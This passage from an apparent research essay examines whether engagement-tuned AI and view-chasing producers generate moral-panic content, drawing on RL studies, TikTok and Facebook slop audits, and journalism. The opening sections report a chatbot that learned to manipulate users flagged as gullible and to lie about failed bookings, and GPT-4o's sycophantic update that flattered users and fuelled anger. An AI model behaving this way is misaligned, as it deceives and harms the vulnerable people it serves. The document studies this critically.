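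These users all rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding them. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible. It learned to encourage those users and to give nearly everyone else sensible advice. For example, when a man called Mateo asked for help with his temper, the chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger if the notes described him as independent, but if they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his stress was their fault.

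The model gave the second Mateo someone to blame, though not for any public threat. The result is more relevant to panic stories because it shows that one model can learn to treat a very small part of its audience differently, without separate tuning for each group.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. In follow-up tests with subtler clues, the model sometimes had more trouble identifying the vulnerable users. Even so, a developer could easily miss the problem, because standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in one, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

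### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

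The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) to too much focus on short-term feedback. It now thinks the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

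OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model flattered people or fuelled their anger, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also doesn't mention panic stories. A chatbot that validates doubts might well encourage someone who already suspects a kidnapping ring, but the user would have to bring up the suspicion first.

### Clicks, hearts and Reddit votes

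In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta used records of real clicks to train AdLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters that suggests new wordings for Facebook ads. They found past ads that were identical except for the text, and trained a second model to predict which text had drawn more clicks. They then used its predictions as AdLlama's reward. Training also penalised long ads and, as in the tuning formula, distance from the original model.

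A ten-week test of AdLlama in 2024 included 34,849 American advertisers. Some received AdLlama, and the rest received a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations.

This is strong evidence that training on past clicks can produce more clicks. But the main results cover clicks and the number of ads, not truthfulness, fear or tone. We also can't infer from the small difference in click rates how much the wording of the ads changed. Advertisers had to select each suggestion before the public saw it, and a business is unlikely to publish an ad about a secret network of child abusers, even if it might get many clicks.

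In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the heart reactions that people leave on replies from the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. In tests on real users, hearts increased by 9.7% for a version trained with a small weight on hearts and by 28% for one with a larger weight, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

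Training a model on heart reactions made its replies more positive and bubbly. When training gave hearts too much weight, the model could repeatedly end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Training on approval therefore doesn't have to make a model more frightening. However, a heart expresses friendly approval, and a parent alarmed by a story about missing children would probably share it or reply rather than give it a heart.

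Reddit votes are closer to the feedback a public post receives. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities to predict whether a comment would do well compared with the one it answered. Its predictions were right 71% of the time. The researchers then used these predictions as a reward to train six models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, training each once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

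With chat prompts, all six models did worse on a test of whether they repeat popular misconceptions. Their general knowledge barely changed, so they had probably not just forgotten facts. Toxicity fell in five models. With Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in three and fell in three, so the prompts seem to matter as well as the reward.

Scott and Roberts describe the loss of truthfulness as consistent, but three of the six models improved with Reddit conversations. Some of this improvement looks suspicious because two of the three ended with almost identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436, although one is about 14 times the size of the other. The evidence from the chat prompts is more convincing and suggests that votes can favour popular misconceptions without favouring rudeness. A politely worded panic story would fit that description, but the researchers did not look for one.

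### A direct test

Nobody seems to have trained a model on audience approval and then counted panic tropes in its output, or published a replication of Moloch's Bargain. Either study would be fairly easy to run. A training run for Moloch's Bargain took one or two hours on one graphics processor, and El and Zou released their simulated environments. Researchers could train the models again and score the news posts with the panic checklist.

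They could also replace the film characters with records of real readers. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) proposes training models on headline test results and uses 32,487 tests from Upworthy. A model trained on clicks from Upworthy's readers might produce fewer panic stories than one trained on clicks from a less cheerful audience.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models learned by imitation, with no reward from an audience. Their output still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when it no longer gave the inflated number of arrests. In a further test, misleading wording was enough to produce the claim when the count in the training posts stayed at 24. A check for unsupported numbers, like the one in Moloch's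 Bargain, would miss output that omitted the false count but still blamed arsonists.

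## How common are panic stories in audits of AI-made posts?

Producers who copy whatever does well are tuning a system's output without training a model. If audiences reward panic stories, these producers should make many of them, and researchers should be able to find the stories in the producers' posts.

The most detailed audit is *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), published by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 TikTok accounts that use generative tools to automate most of their work. The accounts had posted 43,798 items, nearly all made with AI, and drawn more than 4.5 billion views. They post in bulk to find out what TikTok's ranking system and users respond to, which makes them a good place to look for the effects of engagement tuning.

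### How the researchers found the accounts

In July 2025 the researchers set up a new TikTok account in Italy and watched a few dozen AI-made posts they already knew of. Then they scrolled through the "For You" feed, where TikTok recommends videos, watching anything that looked AI-made to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They did this for two hours on each of three days, exported the account's watch history and listed the producers of the AI videos. They identified 383 accounts in all and could monitor 354 of them every day from 13 August to 13 September.

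This method works well for finding automated accounts but poorly for measuring how common each kind of story is. When the researchers watched a video to the end, TikTok recommended more of the same kind. Stanusch and colleagues say this narrowed the range of subjects and probably inflated the number of accounts devoted to women's bodies. The Italian setting also brought in more Italian videos. If the first few clips had been about kidnappers, the final sample might have contained many more kidnapping stories.

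The researchers labeled whole accounts, not individual posts. They drew up the labels after a first look at the material and aimed to capture each account's main themes. One account could have several labels, such as "toddlers", "animals", "storytelling clickbait" or "synthetic (citizen) journalism", their term for fake news reports. Because the labels describe genres, we can't use them to work out how many posts include a secret network or an inflated victim count.

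Only 9,898 of the 43,798 posts went up during the month of monitoring, according to the results section, but the executive summary implies that all of them did. The 4.5 billion views also very probably took more than a month to accumulate, although an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), places them all in one month. The ten most-viewed accounts drew 346 million views that month, so to reach the total, the other 344 would have needed about 12 million each, nearly as many as the account in tenth place.

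### Immigrants, Jews and false news

Eight of the 383 accounts, or 2%, specialised in what Stanusch and colleagues call the "antisemitic" trend. It began with satirical scenes in which Orthodox Jews claim that Cyprus or another place was promised to them thousands of years ago. Some later videos relied on derogatory stereotypes.

The researchers also describe an "alarming presence" of anti-immigrant or racist content, but they don't report how many accounts posted it. Some videos show masses of rafts approaching a country's shore. In others, AI-generated "immigrants" talk to the camera about stealing jobs, abusing welfare and committing crimes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found similar videos on TikTok that autumn, including one in which an inflatable dinghy explodes in a soldier's crosshairs to the tune of *Another One Bites the Dust*.

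The text also gives examples of false news but no total. Some accounts put the logos of ABC News or Sky News on invented reports. The month's busiest account, veritaswebb, was in this group and uploaded 374 videos, or about 12 a day.

Sexualised content was apparently more common than any of these. It appeared on almost a third of the accounts, although the way the researchers trained the feed probably raised that figure.

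Few of these videos are obviously complete panic stories. The raft videos have a folk devil and perhaps an exaggerated number. The Cyprus joke has a folk devil and little else, although older antisemitic conspiracy theories depend heavily on a hidden network. A false news report could contain all six panic tropes or none, since an invented story about an escaped tiger blames nobody. Adding up the accounts in these three groups would therefore not give the number that post panic stories, even if all the counts were available.

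### The most-viewed accounts

Stanusch and colleagues list the ten accounts with the most views during the month. Grouping them by label gives the following totals:

| Labels | Accounts | Views in the month | Share of the ten accounts' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers or animals | 5 | 193 million | 56% |
| Storytelling clickbait | 2 | 92 million | 27% |
| Cartoons, distorted history and other AI slop | 3 | 61 million | 18% |

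None of the ten accounts had a label for false news or anti-immigrant content. The leading account, which posted animals, sports and miscellaneous slop, drew 98 million views. If engagement reliably pushed producers towards panic stories, we would expect at least one of the most successful accounts to specialise in them. The result looks more like the tuning formula example in which animal videos had a higher click rate and displaced the panic stories.

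But we can't be sure that the ten accounts posted no panic stories. The two labelled "storytelling clickbait" could easily have posted some, and they had more than a quarter of the views. Videos under the cute labels can also have frightening plots. In one video from the audit, children fall into a hole and are buried under cement until a cat rescues them. The children are innocent victims, though nobody seems to be to blame.

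Complaints from viewers suggest that other animal videos do have villains. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop. Users described puppies left on railway tracks, a cat that poisons other animals and sells their meat, and an apparent "serial child abductor". One asked why the black cat was always evil. These users were discussing videos that had annoyed or disturbed them, so their examples don't show how common such plots are. Still, a label such as "animals" clearly doesn't rule out panic tropes, so a researcher would have to watch the videos to check for them.

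### Views per video

The audit also gives totals for two accounts that Stanusch and colleagues considered among the most problematic. They describe the pair as posting anti-immigrant political content and false news. One, nocturnal_ai, specialised in anti-immigrant videos mixed with posts about the 2025 Polish elections. The other, realscarytok, repeatedly posted fake news reports. Dividing views by posts allows a rough comparison with the whole sample:

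| Accounts | Views | Posts | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 354 accounts | 4.5 billion | 43,798 | About 103,000 |
| nocturnal_ai | 8,376,027 | 109 | About 77,000 |
| realscarytok | 85,430,403 | 1,333 | About 64,000 |

The two accounts had 25% and 38% fewer views per post than the sample as a whole. Together they made 3.3% of the posts and received 2.1% of the views. For several reasons, this is at most weak evidence against the idea that alarming stories get the most views.

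A few very popular videos can raise an average far above what most posts receive. The ten accounts that uploaded most during the month averaged between 774 and 70,474 views per post, so none reached the overall mean of 103,000. The median of those ten averages was about 5,000. Against that figure, realscarytok and nocturnal_ai did extremely well, and veritaswebb, with 23,411, did fairly well. But accounts that post constantly may get fewer views per video than others, so 5,000 is not a fair benchmark either. The median for all 43,798 posts would be much more useful than the mean.

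A single post can also skew an account's average. The account rabbb.ai, part of the antisemitic trend, drew almost 1.5 million views with 23 posts, or about 65,000 per post. One post had more than 610,500 of those views. Without it, the average falls to about 40,000.

Moderation makes the comparison even harder. Both problematic accounts became inaccessible on 17 October 2025, and the researchers assume that TikTok removed them. The view counts date from 13 September, so the removal did not reduce them. But TikTok may have restricted the accounts earlier or deleted some of their most popular videos. It may also have removed other accounts with even more alarming videos before the researchers could find them. By mid-November, 68 of the original 383 accounts were inaccessible, though some of their owners may have deleted them or changed their names.

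Two accounts are far too few to represent a genre, and the researchers singled them out because they were troubling. The other accounts came from a feed that tends to recommend videos people already like, so unsuccessful accounts of every kind are probably missing. So although the figures give no sign that alarming videos do better than cute ones, they don't show that alarming videos do worse.

Two other samples show how much the answer depends on the comparison. CyberWell's *AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026), from a group that monitors antisemitism online, reports that its collection of AI-made posts received over 30 million views. A news article by Shula Rosen gives the number of posts as 307, which means an average of about 98,000 views each. That is close to the TikTok average, but CyberWell chose the posts for being antisemitic and took them from five platforms. Tell MAMA's *How AI generated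 images fuel anti Muslim anti migrant sentiment online* reports that in a London School of Economics study of 622 posts from prominent far-right sources, pictures of racist conspiracies received about 30% more amplification than other content. Comparing posts from similar sources is a better method, but Tell MAMA's summary is second-hand and doesn't explain how the researchers measured amplification.

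### How much AI slop there is

Other audits measure the amount of AI content but give little detail about its stories. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram in June 2025 for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. They checked the top 30 results by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, while Instagram's top results included only 13 such posts.

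The researchers used searches because a feed changes with the viewer's behaviour, which is the main weakness of their later audit. But search results depend on the hashtags used. The genres they found included politicians as toddlers, false but plausible footage and distorted history. Some of the false footage could have contained a panic story, but the researchers did not classify it that way.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives higher figures. Kapwing sells video-editing software and benefits from the publicity such reports attract. In May 2026 its staff opened a new TikTok account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, to be AI slop, although a heading in the report gives the share as one in three. On a new YouTube account, the figure was 104 of 500.

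Kapwing's staff also checked 10,742 videos under popular tags in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of children's videos, about 34% of health and of history videos, and less than 2% of fitness, music and fashion videos. The staff counted as slop any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality clips and compilations whose scripts and voiceovers were clearly AI-made, so they may have missed AI videos that looked real. They did not record whether any of the videos were frightening. Many panic stories about children are meant for parents, so the high figure for children's videos is weak evidence of how common those stories are.

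### The range of genres

AI slop has covered a wide range of subjects from early on. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) found in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* that the people behind such images seemed to want money or influence and had no obvious ideology. Facebook sometimes recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages and did not realise that AI had made them. DiResta, Reddy and Goldstein mention babies, kitchens, birthday cakes and animals in *FROM SHRIMP JESUS TO FAKE SELF PORTRAITS*. The pages apparently attracted an audience with subjects like these, without stories about kidnappers or secret cults.

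The fact-checking site Lead Stories, whose article on dog rescues belongs to the same series, catalogued many more genres in 2026. Several of them contain panic tropes:

| Genre | Panic tropes |
|---|---|
| A father asks for prayers for his unconscious daughter | Innocent victim, call to act |
| A court sentences an outrageous villain | Folk devil |
| People in authority bully an elderly veteran | Innocent victim, folk devil, perhaps a failing institution |
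| Crowds protest in British cities | Call to act; in some videos, a folk devil and endangered children |
| A medical robot runs from the police | Perhaps a folk devil, but partly a comedy |

Thompson (2026) writes in *Shocking Courtroom Convictions Judged To Be AI* that the courtroom videos may be intended to anger people by using stereotypes about crime. But in these videos the court convicts the villain, so the institution works. The videos about veterans come closer to a panic story. *AI Videos Of Disrespected Old Veterans Disrespect Reality* (Payne, 2026) describes them as a way to turn sympathy and patriotism into anger.

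The protest videos use themes from recent panics but are very vague. Payne's *London Calling To Stop Falling For Fake UK Protest Videos* quotes references to "the current situation in our country", though some videos blame Muslim immigrants for violence. In one, a woman says, "If you care about children and families, follow my profile". She doesn't say who is threatening the children or how many have been hurt. The call to act is now to follow the account, whereas in the 1980s it might have been to fingerprint a child.

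Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) examines videos of runaway robots that look like live news reports. In one, the robot knocks over a popcorn cart, scores a goal and falls into a flower seller's bicycle cart. The video's theme is technology out of control, but it seems unlikely to frighten many viewers.

Much of the series has little to do with panic. Lead Stories' *Fight FAKE Robots Turning Your Feed Into An Arena* (2026) covers robot battles, and other articles cover giant whales, automatic haircut machines, attractive policewomen, fake film sets and insect fights. None of these genres clearly depends on a hidden network or an inflated number, the two elements that most often make one case seem to represent many.

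Because the series covers harmless slop as well as alarming claims, it probably gives a fairer picture than ordinary fact-checks do. But it doesn't show how common each genre is, because Lead Stories typically writes that it has spotted "a number of such videos" without giving a count.

### AI-made posts and other misleading posts

Some academic studies do have a comparison group. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts that X users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. In their notes, users identified 6,024 of the posts as AI-made. A language model classified the tone and subject of every post, and human coders who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

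The model classified 61% of the AI-made posts as negative, compared with 72% of other posts. AI-made posts were also more often about entertainment and seemed less harmful and less believable, but were more likely to go viral. This is evidence against the idea that AI-made posts are unusually frightening.

However, users may flag the two groups for different reasons. A fake picture of a kitten riding a whale can get a note just because it is fake, while posts without AI may be flagged mainly for making misleading claims about something serious. Part of the difference in tone could therefore come from what people choose to flag.

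*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used Community Notes up to January 2026 to build a larger collection of more than 150,000 entries about misleading images and videos. It defined a viral post as one in the top 1% for likes, reposts and replies that month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all flagged images, and the corresponding ratio for AI-made videos was 1.25.

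AI-made posts drew a larger share of their engagement from likes, and a smaller share from replies and reposts, than real pictures with false captions did. That could mean people admired or enjoyed many of them and did not want to argue. But the researchers did not sort the posts by story, so these figures do not separate a viral kidnapping rumour from a viral post about a whale.

False captions were also much more common than AI-made content. They accounted for 60% of the flagged images and 76% of the videos, compared with 16% and 13% for AI. Someone can still start a rumour about a child-stealing gang by putting a false caption on a real video of a van.

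### What a better audit would need

None of these audits can show what percentage of AI-made posts are panic stories. Measuring that would require a random sample of posts, because the results depend heavily on where researchers look. For example, *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) reports that 30% of 66 AI images from 4chan and Twitter were offensive or ideological. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes channels that invent stories about the collapse of states run by Democrats. A sample from those channels would contain far more alarming stories than one from a page about kittens.

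Ideally, researchers would sample posts soon after upload, before moderators had removed any, and track what happened to each one. Most posts in this sample would probably have very few views. A second sample, in which a post's chance of selection rises with its views, would show what people watch. Panic stories could be much more common in one sample than in the other.

The researchers would also have to allow for mistakes in telling AI-made posts from human ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does this for web pages by combining a random sample with the measured error rates of AI detectors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, and that a detector correctly flags 180 of them but also flags 40 human-made posts. If 1% of AI-made posts and 4% of human-made posts are panic stories, about 1.5% of the flagged posts will be panic stories, so the researchers would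 overestimate the rate for AI-made posts by about half.

Next, at least two people should score every post for the six panic tropes without knowing who or what made it, and check its factual claims separately. By a standard calculation, they would need about 2,300 posts in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% in one from 2% in the other.

The second group should consist of human-made posts, since people told panic stories long before AI could. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) offers one way to choose them. To test whether people can recognise AI videos, it paired each one with a human-made video that had a similar topic, action and look, and trimmed the clips to similar lengths. Pairs like these would show whether AI-made videos about missing children contain more panic tropes than human-made ones. They could not show whether AI producers make more videos about missing children,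 because the matching removes that difference. To measure it, researchers would need a random sample of human-made posts too.

Even then, a higher rate among AI-made posts would not prove that engagement tuning had caused it, because producers might have preferred such stories from the start. A more direct test would be to score each account's first fifty posts and its latest fifty, including any that have since disappeared, and see whether panic tropes became more common as the producer learned what the audience liked.

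## How do producers who follow the numbers arrive at these stories?

Post counts don't show why people made the posts, but journalists have interviewed a few producers and examined the lessons they take and give. Reporters mostly chose cases because the posts were hateful or the deception was striking, so the interviews can't show how often view counts lead people to panic stories, but they are better evidence of how it happens.

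### A page called Britain Today

In the week after the US-Iran war broke out in 2026, an AI-generated video of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. It showed him at a lectern in Islamic dress, calling Britain "a proud Muslim country" and praising its "rape gangs". A devout Muslim in Pakistan posted it, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). He told reporters he earned around $1,500 a month from one Facebook page alone. His page Britain Today had 192,000 followers, and he also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran.

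He said he had paid other creators to teach him and had watched YouTube tutorials, one of which he sent to the reporters. In it, the presenter asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news and pastes its summary of the war into CapCut, a video editor that turns the text into a video. The presenter then makes a thumbnail with ChatGPT. A producer who posts the result can see how many people watch it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays some producers through advertisements and bonuses for posts that do well, so it makes sense for them to repeat whatever worked.

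The man told the reporters, in Urdu, that his English was poor and that he had not understood the words in the videos. The Bureau thought he was unlikely to have missed the many visual clues, and Starmer's clothes alone were a strong hint. He also had a reason to plead ignorance, since a British Muslim reporter had just challenged him about the harm to Muslims in Britain. He promised to delete the posts, but many offensive ones stayed on Instagram until Meta removed the account.

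It is easier to believe a weaker version of his claim, in which he knew roughly that the posts attacked Muslims but didn't follow the details or care much about them. "I just knew that I was getting views," he said. His Quran accounts make it unlikely that Britain Today's story came from his own convictions.

### Where the story came from

He may have tried many subjects and kept the one with the most views. Franz Wild, the editor of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes the case roughly this way in a Bureau newsletter, writing that the man "found a topic that performed well". But the published interview doesn't mention any subjects he tried on Britain Today and then dropped.

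The tutorial can't be the whole explanation either. Pasting a chatbot's summary of the war into CapCut would probably produce a dull clip about the war. It seems unlikely to produce a scene of Starmer praising rape gangs unless somebody asked for that scene or scripted it. As in the earlier examples with the tuning formula, the choice of prompt may well have mattered more than the audience's response.

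Copying is the best-supported explanation. The man said he took videos of British protests from Twitter and TikTok and put them on Facebook, which he described as "copy-paste". Britain Today also repeated the "great replacement", an older conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Some of its posts put new captions on real footage. One caption called a public iftar in Trafalgar Square a "colonisation event". These stories were already circulating, and the views gave him a reason to keep posting them. Other people may have found out earlier that such stories did well.

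### Lessons in what goes viral

Geeth Sooriyapura, a Sri Lankan, sells such lessons through an online academy on making money from Facebook. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, and the Bureau traced a network of 128 Facebook pages and groups linked to the academy, with a combined 1.6 million followers and members. According to ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), the training videos recommended politics as the niche most likely to go viral quickly and showed students how to find trending news with ChatGPT.

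Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that Sooriyapura told the Bureau he targeted "old people" because they don't like immigrants, and told students that immigration was a "strong trigger". He also suggested gentler topics, such as religion and nail art. When the Times approached him, he denied wrongdoing and said he only taught people how to make money on Facebook.

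With advice like this, students don't have to discover anything from their own view counts. But the advice may not be reliable. Sooriyapura claims to have earned $300,000 and has shown a screenshot of $1,400 from one page in a month, but anyone who sells courses has a reason to exaggerate. Tang and Wikström, researchers at an Australian university who study the AI slop business, describe a growing industry of middlemen who teach it.

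The network's operators did pay attention to its results. On 13 September 2025, up to 150,000 people attended an anti-migrant rally in London. That day the operator asked the people running the "UK pages" to report their reach, and remarked on getting 10,000 likes within an hour or two. The network's post about the rally eventually received 8.3 million views. The operators had created or repurposed most of the pages since April, and one that had represented a Mexican church abruptly began posting AI-generated anti-migrant content.

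Of all the cases, these changes come closest to a before-and-after comparison, but they don't show that view counts caused the switch. Immigration was also in the news, and students may have just followed the lessons. Some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, and ISD takes this as a sign that the network wanted money and had no political aim. ISD gives no view counts for those posts, so we can't tell whether they drew fewer views than the hostile ones.

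After the war in Iran drove up energy prices, similar pages began posting about fuel. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) identified 13 pages or groups that posted AI content about British fuel production. People in Sri Lanka managed at least four of them. Sooriyapura had shown one of the pages in a tutorial, though he denied responsibility for them. A typical post showed cars packed into a petrol station and asked, "Should the UK produce its own fuel again?" That post would score zero on the panic checklist, but content of this kind drew at least 64,000 likes and 13,000 comments. The producers seem to have followed the news, and immigration lends itself to panic stories more easily than fuel does.

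### What the payments reward

Meta's programme pays for views, plays and engagement, and a charming video can get these as well as a frightening one. Under its rules, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less, though ISD found that Meta enforced them poorly. Producers therefore have a financial reason to look for whatever gets views, but they get no bonus for panic stories in particular.

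Similar incentives have produced very different posts. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines whom Facebook paid for bizarre AI images. They learned how to do this from YouTube influencers and guides on Telegram. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces 340 pages, run largely from Vietnam, that post invented stories about celebrities, sport and politics. These pages make money by sending readers to fake news sites with advertisements. The network reused one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. Of 5,894 posts on its Canadian news pages, 54% were false or unsupported, typically because they attached an invented quotation, statistic or dramatic account to a real topic.

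Some producers of hateful videos may earn very little. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found 11 accounts that had posted racist AI videos and listed products on TikTok Shop, where creators usually receive up to 20% of each sale. TikTok said three had made sales. One of the 11 sold iPhone accessories and had posted a clip of soldiers firing at a dinghy. The most popular video, with nearly 4 million views, was a racist joke in which a man with a megaphone tells South Asian people in a boat that they can land if they promise to wear deodorant.

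Other accounts made money from popular CapCut templates or from selling courses on viral content. A video with a million views might be worth more as an advertisement for a course than for the payments it earns directly.

### Fake murders and missing ballots

One producer changed his stories after looking at his view counts. In *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story*, Larson interviewed John, who ran the YouTube channel True Crime Case Files. John had started with parodies of romantic Hallmark films, which he made with AI and labelled as AI-generated. He thought the most popular one had got about 20 views. He then switched to murder stories, using a formula he had learned by binge-watching the television series *Dateline*: a scandalous affair, a brutal crime and a stunning trial.

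The channel gained about 100,000 subscribers, and John said he earned enough to live on. One video about an invented murder in Littleton, Colorado, had almost 2 million views. But John had removed the AI label when he changed the genre, and he himself concluded that people won't watch videos with such a label, so an unlabelled romance might have done well too.

John's formula is also closer to an ordinary crime story than to a panic story. It has a victim and a culprit, and the trial brings the culprit to justice. Some viewers seem to have added a failing institution themselves when they wrote to *The Denver Post* about the Littleton murder. At least one asked why the newspaper had never covered it.

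In Canada, AI-made news channels produced a story that is harder to trace to an earlier source. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* identified 42 YouTube channels that posed as Canadian news outlets around the April 2025 election. The lab, which investigates disinformation, sorted 771 of the channels' videos by subject and found that the main ones were the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, western separatism and a dispute between Alberta's premier and the federal government.

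Only 23 videos cast doubt on the electoral process. Seventeen videos claimed that ballots had gone missing in Vancouver South, or that the district had more ballots than registered voters. The district had a new name and new boundaries by then, so no district called Vancouver South took part in the election. DFRLab found no reliable news reports or social media posts about such problems in the new district, and it suspects that the AI invented the incident while writing a script.

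If so, a model put new content into the familiar stolen-election story, and it didn't need engagement tuning to do it. DFRLab doesn't report whether these 17 videos did better than the others. False claims that poll workers had taken ballot boxes home were already circulating. Once a script exists, other producers can copy it. Three channels uploaded almost the same video about Prime Minister Mark Carney crying over a ruling on the results, and the most-watched version had 220,000 views.

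Producers of videos about urban decline may know little about the places they show. One fake video has young black men in balaclavas sliding into a "taxpayer funded" water park in Croydon, in south London. Its creator lives in northwest England and told the BBC he had never been to Croydon, according to Prospect's *Anglofuturism and decline porn*. His idea of the place must have come from other people, but we can't tell from this whether he wanted money, political influence or a laugh. The BBC has also traced anti-immigration AI videos to people overseas, according to GB News' *Sadiq Khan blames Maga, Russia and China for 'lie'*.

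### Abducted children and satanic cults

People use AI to make posts about kidnappers and satanists, such as the pictures of rituals on Epstein's island and the video of police rescuing a boy at Orlando airport. A watermark can show which company's tools made an image, but not whether the person who made it had tried other subjects first.

The closest recent case to a stranger-danger scare involves the Cat in the Hat, the children's book character. Euronews' *How a creepy costume led to a TikTok trend* (2026) reports that TikTok users in Britain and Ireland feared a life-sized version of the character was stalking the streets. Cunningham's *‘Cat in the Hat’ stalking Wexford residents is AI-generated, gardaí say* (2026) reports that Irish police told Wexford residents the videos of it near their homes were AI-generated.

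In the United States, some posts said the Cat was coming for particular schools or pupils. Police in Colorado arrested a 14-year-old over one of these posts, and the school increased security, although police found no credible threat. In *Everything We Know About the Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' Trend*, Roberson (2026) found no reports of real attacks by early September. The scare resembles the one in 2016 over menacing clowns near American schools. Roberson doesn't mention payments, and a teenager may have wanted a reaction from classmates more than money.

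Producers can make a missing-children story without AI. People passed off old clips of unrelated events as footage of the police operation that found 163 missing children in Florida, according to Lead Stories' *UNRELATED Video Clips Misrepresent News Of 163 Missing Children Found In Florida* (2026).

There is good evidence that AI-made abduction and satanic stories exist, but no comparable evidence of how their makers arrived at them. None of these reports identifies a producer who chose kidnapping or satanism after seeing that it drew more views than other subjects.

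### The cases on the checklist

The table gives scores for one post from each case. The Sri Lankan example is a false claim that Khan planned to build 40,000 council homes only for Muslims. The lower score includes only tropes that are clearly present, and the higher score also includes those that a generous scorer might accept.

| Post | Clearly present | Possibly present | Score | Closest sense of rediscovery |
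|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain Today's Starmer video | Folk devil, failing institution | Innocent victim, hidden network | 2–4 | Recall |
| Sri Lankan network's claim about homes | Folk devil, inflated number | Innocent victim, failing institution | 2–4 | Recall, perhaps amplification |
| TikTok video of soldiers and a dinghy | Folk devil | None | 1 | Recall |
| Croydon water park | None | Folk devil, failing institution | 0–2 | Unclear |
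| True Crime Case Files' Littleton murder | Folk devil | Innocent victim | 1–2 | Recall of a crime formula |
| Canadian claims about Vancouver South | Inflated number, failing institution | Folk devil, hidden network | 2–4 | Perhaps convergence |
| Cat in the Hat threats | Innocent victim, folk devil | None | 2 | Recall |

The scores rely on journalists' descriptions, and a second scorer could easily disagree. Even on the generous reading, no post scores above 4, while the invented Marsh County post scores 6. But a follower sees many posts from the same page. Britain Today's posts about the great replacement add a hidden network to the enemies and traitors in its other posts. One of the Sri Lankan network's videos adds a call to act by urging viewers to share it if they want Britain to put its own people first. A page can spread most of a panic story over a week without telling the whole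 story in any one post.

The former church page comes closest to showing amplification, but someone may have changed its subject on a teacher's advice. Convergence is harder to show, because these producers often share scripts, footage or lessons. The Vancouver South claims are the best candidate for convergence, but they also follow older stories about stolen elections.

### Ideology, governments and politicians

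Political commitment can produce the same tropes without payments from a platform. Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper, performs songs about immigration and a broken Britain, and one lyric suggests that immigration is a deliberate plot "to globalise the planet". The far-right party Advance UK paid his anonymous makers, the Node Project, for its main campaign video in a 2026 by-election, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026). TikTok said the group was not earning money on its platform, and YouTube said the channel could not earn money there.

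That doesn't prove the makers believed in the cause. Novara Media's *The Chart-Topping Music Producer and Animator Behind a Far-Right AI Rapper* later linked the project to a music producer who had worked mainly with black British grime and rap artists. The party may have been a paying client whose approval mattered more than the number of views.

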